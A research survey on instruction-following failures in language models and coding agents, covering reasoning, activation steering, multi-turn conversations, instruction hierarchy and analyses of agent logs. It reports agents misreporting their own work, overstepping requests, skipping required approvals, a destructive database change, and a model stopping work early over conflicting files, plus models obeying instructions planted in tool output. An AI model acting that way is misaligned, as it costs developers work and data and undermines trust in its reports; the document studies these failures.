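*When Thinking Fails* reports that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. When prompted to think step by step before answering, 13 of 14 models met a smaller share of the constraints in IFEval. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Only Mixtral improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, going from 90.6% to 90.2% and from 85.2% to 84.3%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started above DeepSeek V3, fell from 86.5% to 79.5%. The loss didn't clearly depend on model size either, since Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B both lost 8.3 points. Built-in reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek R1 scored 83.3%, about two points below V3, a comparable model without long reasoning.

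The researchers read through the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word rules, such as using the letter *q* six times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and exceeded a word limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, like an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. These violations look more like other goals overriding the instruction than like the model failing to read it.

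Models could recover much of the loss by reasoning only when it was likely to help. When a separately trained classifier made that choice, Llama 3 8B got back to 69.7%. For some models, reviewing their own answers worked even better. Reasoning had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 63.6% to 57.7%, and self-review raised it to 74.3%. But on ComplexBench, a test with more complicated instructions, self-review made 10 of 14 models worse.

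These results date from 2025 and provide little evidence about current reasoning models. On Tripathi and colleagues' business queries, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, had 660 violations, compared with 812 for the earlier reasoning model o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek R1. The researchers conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters, not just its presence. That is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

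Turning thinking on and off in the same model gives a cleaner test. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* did this with five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and found that thinking helped with some constraints and hurt with others. An overall score can hide this, since gains on one type of constraint can cancel out losses on another.

A model's written reasoning offers another way to locate a failure. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes responses whose reasoning omits or misstates an instruction from those whose reasoning is correct but whose answer departs from it. This roughly matches the difference between an instruction that never registered and one that registered but had too little effect. The match depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer, which isn't guaranteed.

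### How a model represents an instruction

A model must represent an instruction somewhere before anything else can outweigh it. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of tasks with the same input but different instructions, such as stating an animal's usual color or saying whether it can fly.

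Researchers recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, before the model had processed the animal's name. Then they ran the model on the name alone, with a meaningless token in place of the instruction, and patched in the recorded activations. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking, so these activations contain much of the information the model needs for the task. The researchers call them instruction vectors.

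Patching two layers together often helped more than the two separate improvements combined:

effect(layers *i* and *j*) ≥ effect(layer *i*) + effect(layer *j*)

Experiments that change one layer at a time could understate how much attention contributes if several layers work together. This could apply to Rana's experiment, in which replacing only the attention output of single layers changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10.

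A simple classifier could identify the task from the instruction vectors with more than 98% accuracy, even when Bigoulaeva and colleagues reworded the instructions. This was also true of the base models, before any instruction tuning. The researchers then traced how information flowed from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Different tasks used almost the same attention heads in the early layers but different ones in the later layers. The researchers conclude that the instruction vector selects which later parts of the model handle the input, and that a model acquires this ability through instruction tuning. If so, a model can represent an instruction correctly and still not act on it.

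Their instructions were short and clearly separated from the input that followed, whereas real prompts often mix the two. A task such as naming a color also differs from a constraint such as a word limit, which the model has to keep satisfying as it writes.

### Adding an instruction without words

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, worked with constraints of this kind. Activation steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behavior. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in one instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without the demand for valid JSON. For each pair, they subtracted the activations *x* without the instruction from the activations *x*⁺ with it, both taken at the last token of the prompt. The average over many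 pairs gives a direction *u*:

v = average of (x⁺ − x)

u = v / ‖v‖

Dividing *v* by its length ‖v‖ gives *u*, which keeps only the direction. To steer the model on a new prompt, the researchers added a multiple of *u* to the activations in one layer. For format instructions, they chose the multiple so that the activations' component along *u* was as large as it normally is when the prompt contains the instruction.

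The tests used four models with at most 9 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no format instruction, the models met the format constraint about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, the models complied 60–90% of the time without steering, and steering notably improved compliance in two of the four.

That further improvement suggests that the written instruction sometimes registers too weakly. The rise from 10% to 30% shows that the direction contains information about the instruction but captures only part of what the written words do. The direction for answering in Urdu also raised the scores of tokens for "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it seems to mix the language with topics that often appear alongside it. Steering with a direction doesn't prove that a model normally uses that direction when it follows the instruction.

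### Predicting compliance from activations

If a model's activations showed in advance that it was about to break an instruction, software could stop the model and have it try again. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes could predict whether a response would comply before the model had written any of it, even for tasks that were not in their training data. But their predictions were close to guessing for types of instruction they had not been trained on. Shifting the models' activations along the direction that the probes had found raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points.

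The word "know" in the title is a bit generous, because a probe that works for keywords but fails for word counts detects trouble with keywords, not a general awareness of breaking a rule. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing nine kinds of constraint on three models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for one constraint often transferred poorly to others. On Llama 3.1 8B, a general probe for all nine was right 72% of the time, compared with 69–82% for the specialized probes. The general probe beat the specialized ones for topic and sentiment, so there may be a weak shared signal.

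The two studies seem to disagree about timing. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that their probes did no better than chance until the response began, after which accuracy rose to 85–95%. They conclude that models monitor constraints while writing and don't plan for them beforehand. Their design can't support this conclusion, because they had each model process responses from a fixed collection, some written by four language models and others taken from existing texts. A model's activations before the response can't reveal whether a text from another source will meet the constraint, so the early probes would have failed even if models do plan ahead. Heo and colleagues' result is better evidence about whether they do.

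Nearly all of this work uses open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because the experiments require access to activations and become expensive as models grow. Mann and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found the least rebound in one of their two largest. The mechanisms may be quite different in the models most people use. But the behavioral half of Rana's study doesn't require activations, so anyone could repeat it on a commercial model. They could estimate P₀ by asking each question many times without the ban and counting how often the word appears, then add the ban and see whether violations still rise with P₀.

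## Instructions spread over a conversation or in conflict with each other

In the experiments on models' internals, the prompt contained the whole instruction before the model wrote anything. But people often ask for something, look at the answer and then add the conditions they left out. Although the model ends up with the same information it would get from one careful request, it often does much worse.

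*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boy who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that gets all of this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will probably answer 3 hours, and that answer becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. When the melting comes up, the model has to recognize that its earlier answer depended on a guess and discard that answer.

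### Cutting a request into shards

To measure this effect, Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into "shards". The first shard gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds one detail. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one shard per turn and choosing whichever fit the conversation best. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out.

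Splitting an instruction could lose information or make the wording worse, so as a control, the researchers also gave the models all the shards at once, as a bulleted list. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 15 models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original request | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
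| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a math word problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarize documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in the conversations than with the original requests, but only about 5% lower with the bulleted list, so the wording of the shards explains little of the drop. Both percentages are relative, so a fall from 90 to 55 would count as 39%.

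The scoring favored the conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could answer after every shard and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when given a single prompt.

Using fewer, larger shards didn't help much. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the researchers split a request into two parts. But neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

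### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve certain tasks, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each setting and calculated two measures from the scores *S*:

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

They then averaged each measure over all the instructions. Suppose a model's average falls from 90% to 60% on ten instructions. If it now solves six of them in every run and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability is 90.

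The real results were closer to the second case. On average, aptitude was 16% lower in the conversations than with the original requests, and unreliability was 112% higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when they got the full request, but all the models were about equally unreliable in conversation.

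The two measures are crude for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. An instruction that a model solves in two to eight of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall from eight successes to two would therefore change neither number, and a fall from ten to five would count entirely as unreliability. "Aptitude" here means little more than being able to solve the task occasionally. Even so, it shows that inability doesn't explain most of the drop, because the model often solves the same task in another run of the conversation.

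### Early answers that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues propose that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on those answers. On the coding and math tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is only suggestive, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured position against the conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt would count as late, however early it came.

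The length of the answers is better evidence that the models keep old assumptions. When the request was spread over a conversation, the correct programs they eventually wrote were 27% longer on average than those they wrote from the full request. Some of the extra code was presumably left over from earlier attempts.

The strongest evidence comes from an attempted remedy. After the last shard, the researchers told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated all the shards in one list and let it try again. In another version, the user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

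| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier shards repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. But if the researchers had put the same list into a new conversation whenever the first one failed, GPT-4o's total would have been at least 90.9, its success rate with the list alone. The 14-point shortfall must come from the conversation before the recap, or perhaps from the statement that the earlier answers were wrong.

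Deleting the model's earlier replies tests the explanation more directly. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) did this with six models that answer questions about videos, keeping only the user's messages before the final answer. Accuracy rose for all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, but this recovered only part of the loss. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in ordinary chats, models could often give answers of similar quality without seeing their own past replies.

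Other simple remedies did little in conversation. Warning the model that the request would probably arrive in pieces raised scores by about 1%. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Lowering it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the original request came in a single prompt, but in conversation unreliability stayed at around 30, probably because one different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.

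### Disagreement about the cause

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead blame the communication between user and model. They argue that answering early is sensible for a model trained to be helpful, and that the simulated user misleads it by never objecting to a wrong answer. If the model answers 3 hours and the user just adds another fact, the model may treat that answer as accepted.

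That is a fair criticism of the simulation, and it suggests that users should explicitly reject a wrong answer before adding details. But Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't solve the problem, because the prompt lacks information about what the user wants. That can be true of real users, who may never mention a condition, but not of this benchmark, where the model eventually gets every detail and usually succeeds when it gets them all at once.

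Training also helped a lot. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models on math problems split into shards. They first taught each model to wait until it had enough information before answering, then used the model's own behavior on the bulleted list as the target for its final answer in conversation. This closed 75–100% of the gap on math, so the models already had the necessary ability, at least for grade-school problems.

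### Newer models

The problem persists in newer models. When Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33%, compared with 39% in the original test, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10–20%.

Liu and colleagues found a larger drop with GPT-5.2, whose average on four of the six tasks fell from 91.1% to 48.5%. (The paper prints the first figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The researchers revealed the shards in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain the result.

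*ToolTurns* (2026) found a milder decline in a different kind of test. Agents handle a request and then follow-up requests that depend on the conversation so far, but each request is a new task rather than a missing piece of the old one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The judge didn't see the tool results from earlier requests, which may have affected the scores. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

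### Steps out of written order

Even a prompt that arrives all at once can be hard to follow if the model must carry out the steps in a different order from the one on the page. Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) tested this in *RIFT* with trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each prompt had between 10 and 300 numbered questions, each followed by an instruction on which one to answer next. In the linear version, this was always the next question on the page. In the jumping version, which used the same questions, the model had to skip a fixed number of places each time and wrap around at the end, so that with five questions the order might be 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

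The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the six open models, along with their scores when they answered one question at a time.

| Model | One at a time | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
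| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |

Part of the collapse comes from the scoring. The model had to return only a comma-separated list of answers, which the researchers compared with the correct list position by position. If a model skips one question, every later answer can be factually right and still count as wrong. Between 33% and 60% of the answers marked wrong were correct answers to another question in the prompt.

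The experiment by Jaffe and colleagues doesn't establish anything as general as their conclusion that models learn instruction following as a sequential pattern rather than as a reasoning skill. The prompts averaged 155 questions, and the models without thinking had nowhere to record which ones they had already answered. Most people would also lose their place under those conditions. The thinking models did have room to keep track, but they still went in circles or stopped early because they wrongly concluded that they had finished. Nearly all the correct answers in the jumping version came within the first 20 or so questions.

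In a follow-up thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, Reicin (2026) tried prompts that had the model plan first or that spelled out the order. The share of questions the models attempted rose from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. The prompts mostly kept the models from stopping early, but didn't solve the problem of matching answers to the right questions. In a long procedure, it is safer to put the steps in the order the model should follow.

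### Which instruction should win

Sometimes two instructions conflict, and the model can follow only one. Suppose a company tells its support assistant to answer only in English, and a customer asks for a reply in French. Under OpenAI's order of authority, the model should follow the developer's rule. Such an order lets developers build products whose rules hold for every user. It also protects users when an agent reads a web page or file where a stranger has planted instructions.

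How reliably models follow this order depends on the model and on where the conflict comes from. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models. When a user openly challenged a rule in the system prompt, which ranks above the user, the models followed the rule 85.8% of the time on average. When the user didn't mention the rule but asked for an ordinary-looking task that would break it, the average was 83.1%. GPT-5.4 followed the rule 99.2% of the time in the first case and 97.0% in the second.

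Models were less reliable when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. On average, they followed the user 67.7% of the time if the user's request named the tool and 71.6% if it described the desired result. A Claude Opus model scored 100% in both cases. These averages are therefore a poor guide to how the best models perform, but a developer who chooses a cheaper model can't assume that it will ignore instructions in a document.

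Automatic judges make the same mistake. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked judge models to compare responses where the system prompt and the user disagreed. The judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt, and most did significantly worse than guessing on one set of these conflicts. A developer who used these judges to score answers in training could teach a model to wrongly put the user's instructions ahead of the system prompt.

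### Forgotten, misranked or impossible

A model that breaks an instruction late in a session may have forgotten it, as users often assume, but it may also have been given a conflicting instruction. Suppose a project's developer instructions allow only Python's standard library, and after an hour the agent imports pandas. If nobody asked for pandas and a reminder fixes the problem, "forgot" is a reasonable description, even if the rule was still in the prompt. If the user asked for pandas, the agent may have remembered the rule but ranked it below the user's request. If one message asks for pandas and also forbids anything outside the standard library, the agent can't satisfy both demands, so a better memory wouldn't help.

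Forgetting seems to explain only a small part of the failures in the shard experiments. Except for the document summaries, the tasks typically took fewer than 8,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns, and its average score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. With a summary of the conversation, it scored 54.7%. In Kruthof's long sessions on research proposals, models repeated constraints correctly while departing from them.

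Models do neglect some turns, though. When Laban and colleagues had models summarize documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summaries were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for the second or third. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models to maintain a short running memory greatly reduced the performance loss. The trained models also did better than untrained ones when they could see the full history, so the benefit came partly from learning to combine information as it arrived, not just from having less text to read.

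To identify misranking, researchers need to know whether the model would have followed the higher-ranking instruction without any competition. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) runs each task twice, once with only the higher-ranking instruction and once with a contradictory lower-ranking one added:

effect of the conflict = score without the lower instruction − score with it

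If a model fails both with and without the conflicting instruction, the conflict didn't cause the failure. If it fails only when the two conflict, the lower-priority instruction probably caused the failure, either because the model ranked it too high or because the extra text made the prompt harder to follow. Replacing that instruction with a harmless one of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

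A true contradiction between instructions of equal rank needs a different standard, because a model can't follow both. OpenAI's rule that the later instruction takes precedence settles the conflict, but it may not give the result the user wants, as in the contradictory MBPP task about the *n* smallest items. A model that follows one instruction without mentioning the conflict also leaves the user unaware of a contradiction they could easily have resolved.

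### Conflicting rules in instruction files

Coding agents often load standing instructions from several files, which different people may have written at different times. The order of priority among these files isn't always obvious. A project file might contain the user's own rules, a colleague's preferences or advice copied from elsewhere.

OpenAI has warned developers about such conflicts since GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 for Coding* says the model follows instructions much better but, as a side effect, could struggle with vague or conflicting ones, especially in files such as AGENTS.md. Contradictions in these files cause more trouble for a model that follows them closely than for one that mostly ignores them. The guide advises developers to be precise and remove conflicts. For agents that should work independently, it suggests telling the model to make the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and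 document the assumption afterwards.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes a different symptom. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file (instructions for a particular kind of work) may make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early. According to the guide, the model follows longer instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to the contents of files it reads. It is also more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption.

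Pausing is often better than silently choosing the wrong rule, but it is a nuisance when the conflict is trivial or the user has left the agent to work alone. OpenAI recommends checking all the files the model can access and stating that the user's instructions override those in a skill. It also suggests a standing instruction that whenever a skill makes the model pause or depart from the user's intent, the model should name the file, quote the relevant line, and distinguish what the file requires from its own interpretation. This could help a user find an outdated rule quickly, though the model's account of why it stopped may be wrong. OpenAI doesn't publish how often these pauses happen or how much the suggested wording reduces them.

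## Misread requests and broken rules in real coding work

Researchers wrote most of the prompts behind the results so far, often to provoke a particular failure. Tang and colleagues analyzed logs of 20,574 sessions with coding agents to see which failures developers encounter in ordinary work. Developers complained about broken rules more often than about misread requests.

### Finding failures through complaints

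The logs come from two public collections. SpecStory is a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent as text files inside the project, so the chats can be published on GitHub along with the project. Tang and colleagues gathered 14,789 of these sessions, from September 2024 to April 2026, mostly with agents built into code editors. The other 5,785 sessions come from the first release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions with agents that developers run from the command line. Together the sessions cover 1,639 projects.

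A log doesn't record what the developer wanted, so the researchers looked for places where the developer objected. GPT-5.4 read each full session and recorded every breakdown it found, quoting the conversation as evidence. A failure didn't count unless the developer complained, even if the agent had plainly ignored a rule.

This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. Sometimes GPT-5.4 had applied its own standards to criticize the agent, although the developer seemed content. More often it had made claims the log couldn't support, such as that the agent never ran a command, when the log might be incomplete. A second pass removed 46% of the records and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the coverage an average rating of 1.77 out of 2.

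Because GPT-5.4 did all the extraction, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat it on 500 sessions. Opus found 362 episodes in those sessions, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and the mix of failures was similar.

### More broken rules than misreadings

The table shows the percentage of episodes with each kind of failure. An episode can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100.

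| What the agent did | All | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

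Many of the broken constraints were about how the agent should work or how much it should change. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, but the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers required.

The misreadings were usually more forgivable. In the pagination case, the developer had written only "could we paginate?" When the developer then asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that infinite scroll made this unnecessary. GPT-5.4, which also labeled the causes, attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified prompt.

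The other misreadings are harder to blame on the developer. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The question was clear, and the agent should have answered it.

By these labels, about 12% of all episodes were misreadings of an underspecified prompt (44.10% of 26.95%). Underspecified prompts contributed to 15.36% of episodes across all kinds of failure. If the cause labels are roughly right, clearer requests would therefore prevent a minority of the failures developers complained about.

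### What the cause labels can support

The most common cause is "instruction-following failure", which accounts for 36.49% of all episodes and 73.68% of the constraint violations. This is a residual label. It means that the agent had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it, and that no more specific cause fit, so it mostly restates what happened rather than explaining why.

The specific causes are more informative but less common. In 4.91% of constraint violations, the agent followed its default habits over an explicit preference, for example by adding checks for data that was already valid when a developer had asked for a minimal script. Lost context accounted for 4.30% of all episodes, which fits the evidence from split-up requests that forgetting is a small part of the problem. Acting before looking at enough of the project contributed to 11.11% of all episodes and 41.01%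 of the misdiagnoses.

The remaining cases could include both rules that never registered, which *ContextCov* (2026) calls omission, and rules that something else outweighed, which it calls override. A chat log rarely contains enough evidence to tell the two apart.

The cause labels are also less reliable than the failure labels. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed answer 84% of the time on the kind of failure and 72% on the cause, and the experts often disagreed about causes. So the finding that broken constraints outnumber misreadings is more reliable than any ranking of causes.

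### Editors and the command line

Developers complained more often when they worked in an editor, with 0.132 episodes per message compared with 0.051 on the command line. But broken constraints made up about half of the command-line episodes and a third of those in editors. Faulty code made up a larger share of episodes in editors than on the command line.

One plausible reason is that people use editor agents for small steps they check immediately, and give command-line agents larger jobs with more rules to follow. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so moving the same work between the editor and the command line might change little. Among SpecStory sessions alone, broken constraints made up 44.75% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of editor episodes, so the contrast doesn't come only from combining two datasets.

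Among episodes with actual damage, those involving command-line agents were also more likely than those in editors to affect the state of the project, such as which version was live (31.03% compared with 12.70%), and outside systems (7.82% compared with 1.60%).

### The cost, and who noticed

In 90.50% of episodes, the failure only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, and some of these were serious. In one, an agent setting up passwordless login made a configuration change that recreated the user database, and the developer reported losing earlier users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the database again. GPT-5.4 made more errors on severity than on any other label, matching the experts 64% of the time, so the exact split between wasted effort and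 minor damage is uncertain.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, partly because people report problems more readily than they confirm fixes. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an error that an agent fixes before the developer writes anything draws no complaint and so isn't counted as an episode. When a failure did reach the developer, the developer usually had to ask for the repair.

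### Fewer failures, but a larger share of broken rules

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Among the remaining episodes, the share with broken constraints rose, both in editors and on the command line. The share with misreported work also rose overall, though not significantly within either setting. The shares with faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach fell.

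Although broken rules made up a growing share of the total, the total shrank, so agents may well have broken fewer rules while improving faster at writing code. Some of the overall decline may also come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message.

Tang and colleagues can't say which models improved. SpecStory doesn't record which model was used, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labeled responses in the SWE-chat data, which left few responses from other models to compare. The sessions end in April 2026, before the current frontier models came out.

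The data leaves out private projects, and developers who publish their chats may not be typical. It also leaves out failures that developers fixed without mentioning them. Broken constraints may therefore be overrepresented relative to faulty code, because a developer can correct a small bug in an editor but is more likely to complain about an agent that keeps ignoring a rule. The data can also miss misreadings that developers don't notice during the session. For example, if an agent merges two different customers called Ann and ann, the developer may not find out until much later.

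### How often developers push back

SWE-chat gives a better idea of how often developers have to correct an agent. By September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting interruptions. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Some of the objections concern plain failures to do what the user asked. One user asked an agent to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but it started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

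But 46% is not a failure rate. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if it rejects the work, reports that something is broken, or redirects the agent, and redirecting includes supplying information that the user had left out. A developer who thinks of another requirement after seeing a first draft may be working normally. A judge model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success, although the dataset may not include sessions whose output the developer threw away.

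The different definitions also explain why Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per message on the command line. They required evidence of a specific breakdown, and a single breakdown can take several corrections. The two studies share data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### Scoring the rules separately from the task

Logs can't show how often agents obey a rule, because nobody complains when they do. Measuring that requires tasks with a known list of rules. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 coding tasks with rules from sources including the user's request, the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. Each task has about 33 yes-or-no checks, 7,098 in total. Three judge models apply them to the full record of the agent's work, skipping any check whose condition never arose.

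The eight models, all from 2025, passed 79.75% to 85.64% of the checks on average, but they passed every check in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures.

A gap is expected with so many checks. But Opus's failures must cluster in certain tasks, because if they were independent, it would have passed every check in fewer than 1% of tasks.

A model's score on a list of rules also depends partly on the agent program it runs in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all the rules in 16.71% of tasks in Claude Code and 4.44% in Kilo, another coding agent.

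Telling the agents which rules they had broken helped, but most runs still broke at least one. Ding and colleagues took tasks with partial failures, added the failed checks to the request as explicit constraints, and ran the tasks again. The share of these tasks in which the agent met all the rules rose from 38.40% to 45.60% for Opus and from 21.37% to 38.17% for GLM-4.6.

An agent that passes a check may not have been following the rule, because it might have done the same thing anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate these cases by removing rules and watching what agents did. Where this gave no clear evidence, they judged whether a rule went against the agents' defaults. They then scored 12 newer models on all the rules and on just those that went against the defaults.

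Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and every model did worse on the rules that opposed its defaults, by 5.81 percentage points on average. This understates the effect, because those rules also count toward the overall score. They make up about 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the other rules is

5.81 ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 12 percentage points

A developer usually writes a rule down because the agent would otherwise do something else, so the lower score is the more relevant one.

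### What did not matter in an instruction file

Developers get plenty of advice about instruction files, such as keeping them short or putting the important rules first. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested some of it in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Agents without the instruction never wrote this comment in any of 1,669 functions, so coincidence can't explain why agents with the instruction wrote it.

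McMillan varied four features of the files. The table gives the percentage of functions with the comment, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
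| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. McMillan also found evidence that length and contradiction made little difference. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. Position and the number of files could still have an effect of up to about 6 percentage points.

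The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar, though both tasks involved many functions. Only one of the five tasks was mainly about editing existing code, and it differed from the others in many ways, so this gap doesn't establish that agents follow rules less well when they edit.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. On average, each further function had 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment:

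odds for the next function = 0.944 × odds for this one

At that rate, an agent that starts at 70% would be down to about 57% ten functions later. The actual decline was less regular. It was steep for the analytics page and absent on average for a login system. In half of the sessions with any omission, the first came by the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis rather than setting out to test it, so it needs a separate experiment to confirm it.

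In about 10% of sessions, the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, so it had noticed the instruction. It still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those sessions.

The experiment is strong evidence that there is little need to worry about whether a file has 100 lines or 400. It is weaker evidence about contradictions in general, because the rule was trivial, the sessions had a single user message, and the second file contained only one kind of conflict. A contradiction about which database to use might cause far more trouble than one about comments.

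### Instruction files in real projects

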